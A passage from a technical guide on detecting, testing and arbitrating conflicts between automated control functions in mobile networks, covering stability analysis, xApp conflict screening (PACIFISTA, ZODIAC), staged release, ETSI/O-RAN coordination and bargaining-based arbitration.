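Tall, Combes and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks*, treat the problem for any number of functions with different strengths of coupling. In their model, each function adjusts one parameter continuously, at a rate that depends on how far its KPI is from target:

rate of change of *θ* = *A*(*θ* − *θ*\*)

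Here *θ* is the list of all the parameters, *θ*\* is the list of values at which every function meets its target, and *A* is a table in which each row gives the effect of every parameter on one function's adjustments. A function is stable alone if its entry on the diagonal of *A* is negative, but the whole set is stable only if every eigenvalue of *A* has a negative real part. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which a particular combination of errors grows or shrinks, so a single eigenvalue with a positive real part is enough to drive the parameters away from *θ*\*.

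The table *A* shows the strength of each dependency, with zero meaning no dependency. To estimate the other entries, an engineer can move each parameter slightly up and down and record how every KPI responds. Tall and colleagues recommend fitting the entries to many measurements, because single readings are noisy, and keeping a separate table for each set of conditions, such as each hour of the day.

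Unlike the example above, their model assumes small, continuous adjustments, so it leaves out the overshoot that comes from large steps. Under its stability condition, two loops with *c* = 0.8 are stable. They become unstable when *c* exceeds 1, meaning that each affects the other's KPI more than its own. Reducing *g* does not prevent this instability. With *c* = 1.5, errors in opposite directions grow by a factor of 1 + 0.5*g* per cycle, however small *g* is. An operator has to check for both overshoot and this instability, since a set of functions could pass one check and fail the other.

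Combes, Altman and Altman (2012), in *Coordination of autonomic functionalities in communications networks*, found that just two functions at one simulated base station were unstable together for a large set of operating points. One function adjusted how much radio capacity was in use to keep enough users above a minimum speed. The other decided how many users to admit, to hold download times at a target.

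They also simulated copies of a single function that set transmit power at neighbouring base stations. The copies destabilised one another too, and the chance of instability approached 100% as the stations were placed closer together. A dependency map therefore needs a separate node for each copy of a function, because a single node for "power control" could not show this conflict.

Tall and colleagues simulated a 4G network of 19 cells, with three functions running at each of the seven central base stations. The functions balanced load, limited the share of users turned away, and kept enough of each cell's area above a minimum speed. The table *A* showed the instability before the functions ran. When they ran, the busiest station shrank its coverage area but kept transmitting data at high power, which caused interference for neighbours that had expanded to take its users. Speeds in the cells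 drifted further and further from the target.

To stabilise the network, the researchers made each function respond to a weighted mix of its own KPI and those of related functions. The loads evened out in less than ten minutes, but the busiest station missed its speed target. Making that target 20 times as important brought speeds closer to it, but the loads no longer balanced. The weighted mix stopped the drift but could not remove the trade-off between targets, which has to be settled by arbitration.

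Both studies are simulations of radio networks, and their mathematics is accurate only near the settings where the researchers calculated *A*. Nobody appears to have shown the same result with functions in transport, core or cloud systems, although the equations would apply to any loops that affect one another.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Twelve loops with *g* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 form 66 pairs, and every pair is stable because 1 × (1 + 0.1) = 1.1, which is well below 2. The set still fails when all twelve loops run together, so a laboratory that tested only the 66 pairs would wrongly approve it.

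Zolghadr and colleagues proved that checking functions in pairs is enough for their test, however many functions and KPIs there are. For any KPI, one function has the highest lower limit and another has the lowest upper limit. If the ranges of those two functions overlap, all the functions share a range. The proof covers only whether a shared range exists, not whether the network can reach it or whether the functions will settle there.

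For pairwise checks to be enough, each function's acceptable values must also form a continuous range. Suppose three functions share an antenna with three preset beam patterns, A, B and C. The first function works with A or B, the second with B or C, and the third with A or C. Every pair of functions has a pattern in common, but no pattern suits all three.

*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), a paper from outside telecommunications, analyses a group with the same structure and calls it a minimal conflict, because removing any one member would end the conflict. Applied to the antenna example, its result means that the fairest rotation uses each pattern a third of the time, so each function spends a third of its time with a pattern it cannot use.

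Testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical. A hundred functions form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At ten minutes per test, the pairs would take 34 days and the groups of three more than three years. The twelve loops above would pass even if every group of up to ten were tested.

A dependency map can greatly reduce the number of combinations to test. If the map shows that 100 functions fall into 20 clusters of five, with no edges between clusters, only 200 pairs and 200 groups of three need testing. Wadud and colleagues describe a coordination system that uses this idea, dividing a graph of base stations into clusters and giving each cluster its own coordinator. They still had to deal with effects between clusters.

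Calculating the eigenvalues of *A* is even more efficient, because it checks all the functions at once. For the 21 functions in the simulation by Tall and colleagues, *A* has 441 entries, which can be estimated by changing each of the 21 parameters in turn. But both shortcuts rely on the assumption that two functions with no edge between them do not affect each other.

### Links missing from the map

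An implicit conflict passes through a link that nobody has recorded, so searching the existing map cannot reveal it. More careful mapping will record more links and leave fewer such conflicts, but some will remain for several reasons.

Some links exist only under certain conditions. Switching off a carrier does no harm on a quiet night but reduces throughput when a football match ends nearby, so data from quiet nights alone will not show the link. Wadud and colleagues describe a system that detects when conditions have changed and uses a language model to revise its estimates of which measurements matter. They tested it in 32 kinds of simulated environment. It could help an operator notice that a map of these links is out of date, but it does not compare pairs of conflicting functions.

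Other functions affect one another through something the map leaves out. Suppose an energy-saving function switches off a site at night and its phones move to a neighbouring site. The router link serving the neighbouring site fills up, and a traffic function in the transport network diverts some of the traffic to a longer route, which slows down a video service. A map of the radio network would contain the energy-saving function but not the router link, the traffic function or the longer route. The published maps cover radio functions, so none of them would show a chain like this.

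New functions and software upgrades also add links. For example, an upgraded function may start reacting to a KPI it previously only recorded, without any change to its subscriptions.

Adamczyk and Kliks propose a detector for implicit conflicts, but it works after an action has affected the network, so it cannot prevent the original harm. Wadud and colleagues found no study that completed every step on a physical controller: detecting an unrecorded side effect, finding its cause, correcting it, and confirming that the network recovered.

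An operator can at least mark the gaps in the map. Each possible link should be labelled as a known effect, no effect found in a test, or not tested. Where a test found no effect, the entry should also give the test conditions. An engineer who looked up the switched-off carrier would then find "no effect on throughput, tested at night with low traffic", and would know to test it again before match day.

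## Testing functions together before they go live

An operator can find some conflicts before customers notice them by testing each new or updated function alongside the functions it may affect, then releasing it to only a few cells initially. The load balancer LB-07 is overdue for testing because its last recorded test was of an earlier version.

### The admission procedure

| Step | What the operator does | What has to be true to continue |
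|---|---|---|
| 1. Test alone | Runs the function in a simulator or laboratory network, in quiet, busy and unusual conditions | It meets its target, changes only what its record lists, and stops when locked |
| 2. Test together | Adds the functions that the dependency map links to it | Every function's KPIs stay within agreed limits, and the settings stop swinging |
| 3. Predict | Estimates the joint effect in combinations and conditions that nobody tested | The predicted loss, plus the prediction's usual error, is tolerable |
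| 4. Release | Switches the function on in a few live cells, with an engineer on duty | No KPI crosses a limit that calls for an immediate stop |
| 5. Compare | Measures those cells against similar cells without the function | The benefit is real, and any harm to other functions is tolerable |
| 6. Widen or withdraw | Adds more cells in stages, or removes the function and restores the old settings | Each larger stage passes the same comparison |

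LB-07 and the handover function HR-03 would both pass the first step because each meets its own target when it runs alone, but they would fail the second step because together they would keep moving cell B's handover offset back and forth.

The operator should write down its limits before the tests begin. An engineer who has just seen a large energy saving may be tempted to accept a loss of throughput that nobody would have agreed to beforehand. The third step also needs a margin for error. If the operator can tolerate a 10% loss and the predicted loss is 5%, but such predictions are often wrong by 8 percentage points, the function needs another joint test.

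Admission can also come with conditions. TM Forum's *autonomy breaks without coordination* describes a system that checks each proposed change against the operator's current goals and service commitments. The system can accept an energy-saving action, limit it to fewer cells, delay it until traffic is lower, or reject it. An operator could similarly admit a whole function but let it run only at night.

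### PACIFISTA: comparing functions that ran separately

The second step, testing a new function with each one already running, takes 200 runs if there are 20 running functions and ten conditions to cover. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to screen the combinations using only ten runs of the new function by itself.

The developer first lists the parameters that the function sets. The operator then runs the function in a test environment under each condition, such as a particular number of phones, traffic level and pattern of movement. The software records the function's settings and the resulting KPIs and turns each into a cumulative distribution, *F*(*x*), which is the share of samples at or below *x*. If *F*(20) = 0.7 for resource blocks, the function assigned 20 blocks or fewer in 70% of the samples. These distributions make up the function's profile.

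To compare two functions, the software calculates two distances between their distributions:

K-S = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

INT = √( (1/*L*) ∫ |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| d*x* )

K-S, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. INT is based on the area between them. Both measures run from 0 to 1. *L* is the range of *x*.

Suppose three functions always assign 10, 12 and 40 blocks respectively, on a scale from 0 to 50. The K-S distance between the first function and either of the others is 1, because their values never overlap. The INT distance is √(2/50) = 0.2 between the first two and √(30/50) = 0.77 between the first and third. K-S is therefore good for detecting that two functions disagree, and INT is better for measuring how much.

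The severity index combines the distances for the KPIs that matter to the operator, for instance by averaging them. The operator sets a tolerance between 0 and 1 and gives each function a priority. PACIFISTA first admits any functions without conflicts. It then goes through the rest in order of priority and admits each one only if its severity index with each function already admitted is within the tolerance.

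#### What the testbed showed

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested eight xApps on Colosseum, a radio network emulator, in a scenario that reproduced part of Rome. One base station served six devices within 50 metres and divided 50 resource blocks among three slices, one each for broadband, low-latency services and simple connected devices. Every 250 milliseconds, five of the xApps drew a new allocation at random around a fixed average, which made their behaviour easy to predict. The other three had learned by trial and error to pursue a shared goal.

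These are the severity indexes for the five random xApps in the broadband slice, averaged over throughput and the amount of data waiting to be sent:

| | xApp 2 | xApp 3 | xApp 4 | xApp 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xApp 1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| xApp 2 | | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| xApp 3 | | | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| xApp 4 | | | | 0.00 |

The distance of zero between xApps 4 and 5 is almost certainly a mistake. It would mean that their KPI profiles were identical and that both were equally far from xApp 1, but the table lists their distances from xApp 1 as 0.33 and 0.59.

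An operator that ranked the xApps in order from xApp 1 to xApp 5 would admit only xApps 1 and 2 at a tolerance of 0.25, and xApps 1 to 4 at a tolerance of 0.5. The ranking also affects the result, because an operator that put xApp 5 first would exclude xApps 1 and 2 at a tolerance of 0.5.

Although xApps 1 and 2 had similar policies, broadband throughput was 16% lower when they ran together than when xApp 1 ran alone. For xApps 1 and 5, the loss was 32%. The paper reports that median throughput for this pair fell by about half, so 32% is not a worst case. In an eight-minute run, the researchers kept xApp 1 active and changed its partner every two minutes. The more the partner's policy differed from xApp 1's, the more the number of blocks varied.

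The conflict barely harmed the low-latency slice, with severities of no more than 0.02, because that slice needed little capacity. Adding xApp 2 gave it 51% more blocks and cut its waiting data by 84%. The same conflict harmed one service and helped another, which is a good reason to set a separate tolerance for each KPI and slice, as PACIFISTA allows.

The index has no unit, so a tolerance of 0.25 does not mean a 25% loss of service. A severity of 0.21 went with a 16% loss on this testbed, but it could go with a different loss elsewhere. The researchers left modeling that relationship to later work.

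The index also measures how differently two functions behave when run separately, which is only indirect evidence of how they behave together. Two copies of the same function have identical profiles, so their severity is zero. Yet in the simulations by Combes and colleagues, copies of a power-control function at neighbouring base stations destabilised one another, which a testbed with a single base station could not have shown.

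### Predicting the combined performance

*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, a 2026 follow-up from the same group, uses the profiles to estimate how the network will perform when two functions set the same parameter. It assumes that the latest instruction always takes effect, so a function that acts more often has more influence. If function *i* acts every *τ*ᵢ seconds, the predicted distribution is:

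*F*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*x*), where *w*ᵢ = (1/*τ*ᵢ) / (1/*τ*₁ + 1/*τ*₂)

A function that acts every 2 seconds gets a weight of 5/6 against one that acts every 10 seconds.

Functions that act at equal intervals do not always have equal influence. LB-07 and HR-03 both act every 15 minutes, but HR-03 acts five minutes after LB-07, so LB-07's offset is in force for a third of the time and HR-03's for two-thirds. With equal weights, the predicted average load in cell B would be 84%. Weighting by time in force gives the correct 86%, and the researchers recommend this adjustment.

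A test of the method on Colosseum used one base station, three phones, an energy-saving xApp and a throughput xApp. The table gives the K-S distance between the predicted and measured distributions in the broadband slice, with the INT distance in brackets.

| Energy-saving xApp acts every | Throughput xApp acts every | Resource blocks | Throughput | Data waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | 0.21 (0.06) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.18 (0.03) |
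| 2 s | 10 s | 0.45 (0.12) | 0.17 (0.03) | 0.26 (0.01) |
| 10 s | 2 s | 0.29 (0.10) | 0.08 (0.01) | 0.28 (0.01) |

The throughput predictions are good. The worst error, 0.45, is for block allocation. It means that for some number of blocks, the predicted share of samples at or below that number was off by 45 percentage points. The energy-saving xApp lowers its allocation in small steps and keeps enough blocks to meet demand, so when the other xApp was also running, it seldom reached the low allocations recorded when it was profiled alone.

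The method also has a more basic limit, which shows in the figures for waiting data. A weighted average always lies between the two curves it combines, and the xApps' separate curves for waiting data were never more than 0.13 apart, but the prediction errors were 0.18 to 0.28. Part of the measured curve must therefore have been outside both separate curves, so running the xApps together changed the queues in a way that no weighting of the profiles could predict. The small INT distances suggest that the measured curve was outside them over only a narrow range. The researchers warn that predictions may be less accurate when functions respond strongly to each other, which is when operators most need to know about problems in advance.

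### Searching for the conditions that provoke a conflict

A joint test can miss a conflict if engineers choose the wrong conditions. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses data from separate runs to search for conditions in which two xApps are likely to conflict.

Their software first trains neural networks to imitate each xApp and to predict the network's next state. It trains several versions of each, because disagreement among them is a sign that a prediction is unreliable. It then trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic examples, on complete recordings of the separate runs. Finally, it steers this model towards sequences in which the xApps conflict severely, and penalises those that depart from the network's learned behaviour or rely on uncertain predictions. This produces a list of starting states and phone movements that engineers can replay in a joint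 test.

In the more realistic of two simulators, with six base stations and ten phones, 75% of ZODIAC's 20 highest-ranked conditions caused a conflict, compared with 68.5% for the next-best search method and 5.5% for random conditions. Across all four scenarios, ZODIAC led the next-best method by 5 to 7 percentage points, a smaller margin than the "over 20%" in the paper's abstract. In the realistic simulator, only 37% of ZODIAC's top 50 conditions caused a conflict.

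Engineers have to define the conflict before the search starts, so the search cannot find kinds of harm they haven't described. In one scenario, the conflict was a base station transmitting at minimum power while serving at least two phones.

Fang and colleagues also prove that separate tests have a limit that more data cannot remove. They write the network's next state, apart from random noise, as:

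next state = *f*₀ + *f*ₐ + *f*ᵦ + *f*ₐᵦ

Here *f*₀ is the outcome with neither function active, *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ are the effects of each function alone, and *f*ₐᵦ is the extra effect of having both. Suppose one function alone adds 2 points to a cell's load and the other adds 3. Together they might add 5 points or 15, and testing each separately would give the same results in both cases, because *f*ₐᵦ is zero whenever either function is inactive. ZODIAC's guarantee depends on an assumed maximum size for this term.

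The proof also applies to PACIFISTA's profiles. An operator can use separate tests of each function to decide which pairs and conditions to test first, but not to clear a pair to run together.

### Using past changes, joint training and merged functions

Wadud and colleagues describe a method by Armstrong and colleagues at Ericsson in Ireland that needs no laboratory runs. It uses an operator's records from about 800 cells to predict how a proposed configuration change will affect KPIs, based on what happened in cells that behave similarly. These records are much closer to a real network than a testbed with six devices is. However, the prediction depends on how the software defines similarity, and the survey warns of spurious correlations, like the one between LB-07's low offsets and slow evening video. The records also offer little guidance on settings that no cell has used, or on how a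 new function will respond to other functions.

Some researchers try to prevent conflicts by training functions together. The survey describes a study by Iturria-Rivera and colleagues in which one xApp for power and another for resource blocks performed better when trained together than when trained separately. The functions have to exchange information, and each has to adapt while the other is changing. Competing vendors would have to train their functions together. According to the survey, the biggest difficulty is scaling joint training to many functions.

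Erdöl and colleagues instead merged separately trained xApps into one model by policy distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce the decisions of several existing ones. A single model cannot send two contradictory values for the same setting. But the operator can no longer switch off one of the original functions while keeping the others, and one entry in the register has to replace several.

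These methods differ most in the work they create when an operator that already runs *n* functions wants to add one more.

| Method | Work for one more function |
|---|---|
| Joint tests in pairs | *n* new pairs, each in every condition |
| PACIFISTA profiles | One run in each condition, then *n* comparisons by software |
| Performance prediction | The same profiles, plus a calculation for each combination and set of intervals |
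| ZODIAC | Separate-run data and a model of the new function, then a search for each pair |
| Historical prediction | No laboratory run, but a prediction for each change the function proposes |
| Joint training | New training with every function it has to cooperate with |
| Merging | Retraining the merged model and testing all its tasks again |

Profiles suit an operator that often adds functions from different vendors. PACIFISTA's prototype took about 20 seconds to evaluate the conflicts once the profiles existed. Joint training and merging make more sense for a small, stable group of functions from one supplier.

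Updating a function can take as much work as adding a new one. If a vendor changes how its xApp makes decisions, the old profile no longer describes the xApp, and a merged model will keep imitating the old version until someone retrains the model.

### Digital twins and their errors

A digital twin, a simulation kept close to the state of the real network, lets engineers run functions together without risk to customers. They can also use it to evaluate individual changes while the network is running.

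An inaccurate digital twin can still identify the best option if it is wrong about every option in the same way. Suppose low transmit power would actually score 50 on the operator's scale and high power 55. A twin that overestimates both by 10% still picks high power. Now suppose low power is better, at 55 against 50. A twin that underestimates the interference from high power might predict 56 for low power and 60 for high power, which would lead the operator to choose the worse option. As traffic and interference change, a twin can develop such errors even if it was accurate when engineers calibrated it.

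*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks a digital twin's predictions against the live network and stops using them when they become unreliable. In the paper's simulation, an energy-saving xApp and a coverage xApp request different transmit powers for the same cell. The twin predicts how well each possible compromise would balance throughput against power consumption. After each action, the software compares the prediction with the measured result and updates a running average of the error, in which recent errors count most. When the average exceeds a threshold, the software switches to the best action it has already observed on the network.

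The switch takes time. Suppose each update keeps 80% of the old average and adds 20% of the latest error, and the threshold is 5. If the average is 2 and the twin then starts making errors of 10, the average rises to 3.6, 4.9 and 5.9 over the next three updates, so the software applies three poor recommendations before it stops following the twin.

The researchers measured regret, the gap between the result achieved and the best result possible. Under a severe drift of 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power, regret was 0.55 with the check and 11.19 with a method that always followed the twin. The check requires an initial calibration period and assumes that the best action stays roughly the same, so a setting that worked well on quiet evenings could be a poor fallback when a football match ends nearby.

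This safeguard is also less useful for deciding whether to admit a new function, because engineers have no measurements of that function from the live network yet. They can check whether the twin reproduces the behaviour of existing functions, but they can't confirm its predictions about the new one until that function is released live.

### The quality of the evidence

Adamczyk's 2023 paper, *Challenges for conflict mitigation in O-RAN's RAN Intelligent Controllers*, listed testing and evaluation methods among the field's main difficulties. The November 2026 survey by Wadud and colleagues shows that these methods are still a main difficulty. Of the 71 papers on Open RAN in the survey, 41 rely on simulation, 19 use a controller or testbed, and five analyse existing data. Ten of the 15 papers on cognitive networks use simulation, as do all the papers on self-organising networks.

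The survey found no shared benchmark for any of the three types of conflict, or for a network's recovery after someone intervenes. One team's 90% detection rate may therefore come from an easier test than another team's 75%. Wadud and colleagues propose a common set of tests, starting with two functions, such as load balancing and handover optimisation, and continuing to larger groups with known causes of conflict and real traffic. Operators could then ask every vendor for results from the same tests.

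Evidence at the scale of an operator's network is scarce. The two studies of about 800 cells used historical data and did not control a live network. The physical experiments are small, typically with one base station and five or six phones. Some simulations are larger, but only in one respect. For example, a synthetic test with 50 xApps can show that software can handle many requests, but not that 50 products from different vendors will work together. Several of the studies of self-organising networks also omit the random seeds needed to repeat their simulations.

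These studies support using the tests to reject functions. If two functions make conflicting changes to the same setting in a laboratory with six phones, an operator has good reason not to run them together until someone fixes the problem. A pass is much weaker evidence that they will work together in a live network, because the laboratory leaves out most of the neighbouring cells, other functions and unusual events they will encounter there.

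### Releasing a function in stages

A staged release lets the operator observe how functions interact in live cells while few customers are exposed. Testing the functions separately cannot reveal these interactions, and a digital twin may get live conditions wrong.

The trial should start in neighbouring cells. If the operator scatters the first cells across the country, no two copies of the function will affect each other, and the trial will not reveal the kind of instability that Combes and colleagues found. Later stages should use larger groups of neighbouring cells, because a group of ten copies may be stable even if a group of twelve is not.

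The comparison cells should have similar traffic but be far enough away that the function does not affect them. Suppose average throughput falls from 30 to 27 megabits per second in the trial cells, and from 30 to 29 in the comparison cells because traffic has grown everywhere. The function then accounts for a loss of about 2 megabits per second. If the operator had agreed to tolerate a loss of at most 1, it should withdraw the function, even if the energy savings are large.

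A trial without harmful actions does not justify releasing the functions across the whole network at once. At four actions per cell per day, a 20-cell trial produces 1,120 actions in two weeks. Even if none causes harm, the true rate of harmful actions could be as high as 3/1,120, or about 0.27%. A network of 2,000 cells would produce 8,000 actions a day, so that rate could mean 21 harmful actions daily. Expanding to 100 cells and then 500 gives the operator more evidence before it takes on that risk.

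The trial also has to include the conditions the function will face in service. Two quiet weeks show little about how it will behave on match days, so the operator should keep it out of the cells around a stadium until a trial has covered a large event with engineers watching.

Releasing a function in stages is harder outside the radio network. An operator can still try a routing function on a few routers whose traffic has a working alternative path, or run a new core function for a small share of subscribers. If a function can only act on the whole network at once, the operator can first have it make recommendations and compare them with what engineers decide. This does not show how other functions would respond to its changes, so its first changes should need approval, however well it did in the laboratory.

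## Settling conflicting actions while the network runs

Tests cannot catch every conflict before release, so some functions will still make competing requests on the live network. Arbitration decides which request takes effect, and with what value. In cell B, the load balancer LB-07 needs a handover offset of about −2.7 dB or lower, while the handover function HR-03 needs about −1.7 dB or higher, so the operator needs a rule for choosing the offset.

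### One request, from function to network

Suppose HR-03 set the offset to −1 dB at 17:05, and LB-07 requests −3 dB at 17:15. The operator has given handover failures priority over load.

1. The management platform holds LB-07's request instead of passing it to the base station.
2. The platform checks that LB-07 has permission to change the offset and that −3 dB is within the allowed range of −4 to 0 dB. It then looks for other functions that use the same setting, and finds HR-03's change from ten minutes earlier.
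3. The arbiter, the software that settles conflicts, estimates the effect of each possible offset. At −3 dB, failures would rise to 4%. It chooses −1.6 dB, which keeps failures at 1.9% and lowers load from 90% to about 86%.
4. The platform sends −1.6 dB to the base station and reads the setting back to confirm the change.
5. The platform notifies LB-07 of the value it applied, the reason, and the earliest time for a new request, so that LB-07 does not ask for −3 dB again in its next cycle. It also notifies HR-03, whose −1 dB is no longer in force.

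Researchers have tried interception on real equipment. Wadud and colleagues describe a testbed where Sultana and colleagues routed every control message through a conflict-mitigation function, which stopped low-priority xApps' requests from reaching the base station. Throughput improved in a conflict over one slice's resource blocks. The researchers did not report how much delay the extra step added.

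### The coordination entity in TS 28.567

ETSI's TS 28.567 has a coordination entity settle conflicts between closed control loops. This coordinator can itself be a loop, a machine-learning model or other software. The specification compares three designs. In the first, the loops negotiate directly with each other, which can overload the management system with messages. A hundred loops form 4,950 pairs, but need only 100 connections to a central coordinator. In the second, the coordinator also carries out every action, which concentrates too much responsibility in one place. The specification recommends the third, a compromise in which loops coordinate through the coordinator but carry out their own actions.

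This compromise relies on each loop to follow the coordinator's instructions, which a faulty loop could ignore. An operator can guard against this by having loops send their changes through an interface that rejects any the coordinator has not cleared.

The specification has seven procedures for different kinds of conflict.

| Procedure | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| CONF_01 | Loops have overlapping scopes or want different outcomes in the same scope | Assign scopes and outcomes by rules |
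| CONF_02 | Loops start at times that disturb each other | Run them in a set order, such as handover optimisation after energy saving |
| CONF_03 | A second loop acts before the first loop's change has taken effect | Compare the proposed changes and reduce simultaneous ones |
| CONF_04 | A later action undoes an earlier one | Look for values that keep flipping, then apply priorities or recommend changing a loop |
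| CONF_05 | Loops acting at about the same time pull related KPIs in different directions | Look for KPIs that swing together, and review large changes in advance |
| CONF_06 | The same problem, with actions further apart in time | Choose a compatible set of action plans and schedule them |
| CONF_07 | A loop shares settings with other software, such as a self-organising function | Inform the loop of the latest change and who made it, so that it can choose a value in a favourable range |

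LB-07 and HR-03 fall under CONF_04 if each change takes full effect before the next one, and under CONF_03 if it does not.

Under CONF_05, loops should make small changes when the effect is unclear. Before a large change, a loop reports the improvement it predicts and its confidence in that prediction, and the coordinator can refuse the change. A loop with a consistently good record can become exempt from further coordination. An operator should cancel that exemption whenever another function starts work in the same cells.

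TS 28.567 leaves many details of the procedures open, including exactly what information loops exchange under CONF_04 and how to set the thresholds at which a worsening KPI requires action under CONF_05.

### Delegation and escalation

In ETSI's ZSM 009-1, some loops form a hierarchy. A superior loop *delegates* a goal to a subordinate loop, along with limits on how the subordinate may pursue it and conditions for requesting help. The subordinate must acknowledge the goal and may negotiate if it can achieve only part of it. If it later fails to reach the goal, it *escalates* the problem to the superior.

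In cell B, a regional loop might delegate the load target to LB-07 and the failure target to HR-03. If LB-07 cannot get load below 80%, it escalates the problem to the regional loop, which has options that LB-07 lacks, such as switching on a spare carrier or relaxing the load target to 87% until the evening rush ends. If none of those options is acceptable, the problem should go to an engineer.

Under TS 28.567, a loop can also escalate a decision when its confidence falls below a threshold, which the operator sets on a scale such as 0 to 10. For example, an energy-saving loop that cannot work out a safe order for switching off cells during a fault can refer the decision to a recovery loop. Each vendor decides how its loop calculates confidence, and a loop that always reports 9 will never escalate on this basis if the threshold is lower.

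Loops of equal rank can cooperate by exchanging goals and adjusting their own policies. A coordination service compares their plans before the loops act. ZSM 009-1 requires this service to report conflicts and optionally allows it to recommend a better combination. The specification leaves most capabilities for coordination after an action to future work.

### The O-RAN specifications in October 2026

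The O-RAN specifications handle conflicts separately at different interfaces. For xApps, Wadud and colleagues cite a specification that lets the controller ask the conflicting xApps, or a separate helper xApp, to help detect, avoid or resolve a conflict. The specification defines which component sends each request and which one answers, but leaves the choice of assistance to each implementation.

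The October 2026 release summary adds conflict management to the management platform's responsibilities. This covers conflicts between configuration changes and conflicts between policies sent over A1, the interface through which the non-real-time controller guides the near-real-time one. The survey found no standard coordination interface for dApps.

None of these documents sets a single arbitration objective for all the interfaces, so two platforms could both comply and still settle the same conflict differently. One could protect the most important function, while the other could choose a compromise. An operator therefore has to ask each supplier which rule its platform applies and check that the rules at different interfaces do not conflict.

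### Fixed priority

The simplest rule is to apply the request from the highest-ranked function. ORIGAMI, a system by Rahman and colleagues described in a survey by Wadud and colleagues, uses this rule on a 5G testbed. xApps publish their requested actions, a mediator checks them against the operator's intents, and only the valid request with the highest priority goes to the base station. The test covered only direct conflicts.

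Fixed priority is fast and easy to explain, so it suits settings where one service must always take precedence, such as emergency calls. It works badly between functions of similar importance. If HR-03 always outranked LB-07, the offset would stay at −1 dB and cell B would stay 90% full, even though −1.6 dB would relieve some of the load without breaking HR-03's target. TS 28.567 has only ten priority levels, so an operator with a hundred functions also needs a rule for conflicts between functions on the same level.

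### Waiting times and deadbands

An arbiter can also make functions wait until the effect of the last change is visible. AURA does this for rApps that share radio capacity. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) explains how AURA's designers chose the waiting time. An agent acts every 5 seconds, the measurements take about 1 second, and writing a new allocation into the base station takes a median of 0.26 seconds. The designers round the total up to about 7 seconds and set the wait at 8. Their software won't start an experiment unless the wait is longer than the estimated delay.

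The right wait depends on the system. AURA's test setup delivers new settings by rewriting a file, and its designers warn that a production interface could have a different delay. An 8-second wait would be too short for HR-03, because its failure figure covers the previous 15 minutes. A 20-minute wait would give the figure time to reflect the latest change, and would limit cell B to three offset changes an hour instead of eight.

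Waiting slows the conflict in cell B but does not settle it, because the two targets are still incompatible. Deadbands can settle it. Suppose LB-07 acts only when load exceeds 85% and HR-03 acts only when failures exceed 2.5%. Neither function acts while the offset is between −2.0 and −1.8 dB, and the offset can stay there if the functions' steps are small enough to land in that range. But load will then stay at 84% or 85%, and failures at 2.3% to 2.5%. This relaxes both targets, so the operator should review the service figures before choosing it.

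Waits and deadbands suit slow functions whose targets are nearly compatible. They are a poor fit for urgent requests, such as restoring coverage after a site fails, unless the operator exempts those requests from the wait.

### Meeting the most service thresholds

QoS-Aware Conflict Mitigation (QACM) looks for a value that meets the KPI thresholds of as many xApps as possible. It predicts every xApp's KPI for each candidate value and checks which would miss their thresholds. It can give some thresholds more weight than others.

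Cell B shows why QACM can work better than averaging. Averaging the two requests gives an offset of −2 dB, at which load would be 84% and failures 2.5%, so both functions would miss their targets. An offset of −2.7 dB satisfies LB-07, and −1.6 dB satisfies HR-03. If a third function needed load below 85% to keep video speeds up, two of the three functions would meet their targets at −2.7 dB, so QACM with equal weights would choose that offset.

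Counting satisfied functions can give a vendor extra influence. A vendor that splits one function into three with the same goal gets three votes instead of one, unless the operator assigns weights to services rather than functions.

QACM suits conflicts where service agreements set clear limits and the operator can predict KPIs accurately. Wadud and colleagues note that it needs a KPI predictor for each xApp and assumes that other software has already detected the conflict. The evidence for QACM comes from simulation. A companion study on a transmit-power conflict simulated four base stations and 100 phones.

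xTRUCE takes a related approach when no value satisfies everyone. It keeps physical limits and the operator's own limits fixed, then relaxes the xApps' targets in order of priority. With HR-03 ranked first, it would keep failures below 2% and relax LB-07's load target from 80% to about 86%. This gives staff a definite figure to accept or reject. xTRUCE's evaluation included real radio transmissions as well as simulation.

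### Bargaining

Thresholds treat small and large violations the same. Bargaining methods instead score how well each possible setting serves each function, and use these scores, called *utilities*, to look for a fair compromise. Many maximise the product of the utilities. If a setting gives one function a utility of zero, the product is also zero, so the arbiter avoids that setting even if every other function would benefit.

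Suppose *x* is a transmit-power setting from 0, the lowest allowed, to 1, the highest. A coverage function has utility *x*. An energy-saving function has utility 1 − *x*², because the first increases in power cost it little and later ones cost more. The arbiter maximises:

*x*(1 − *x*²) = *x* − *x*³

The slope of this curve is 1 − 3*x*², which is zero at *x* = 1/√3 = 0.577. At that point, the coverage function's utility is 0.577 and the energy-saving function's utility is 0.667.

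Giving some functions more weight can improve the overall result. According to Wadud and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues found that weights raised performance by up to 7.7% in an artificial example with two functions. The gain was only 2% in a simulation of a network in Hamburg. Bargaining suits slow decisions where a compromise is workable for every function, but it is a poor choice when one function protects a safety limit.

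#### What a false report can gain

Now suppose the coverage function falsely reports its utility as *x*², which understates how useful medium power is to it. The arbiter then maximises *x*²(1 − *x*²), and its chosen setting moves to *x* = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Setting *x* | 0.577 | 0.707 |
| True utility of the coverage function | 0.577 | 0.707 |
| True utility of the energy-saving function | 0.667 | 0.500 |
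| Product of the true utilities | 0.385 | 0.354 |

The function that misreported gains 0.130, the other loses 0.167, and the true product falls by 8%. A larger misreport does more harm. If the coverage function reports *x*⁸, the setting rises to 0.894 and the energy-saving function is left with 0.2.

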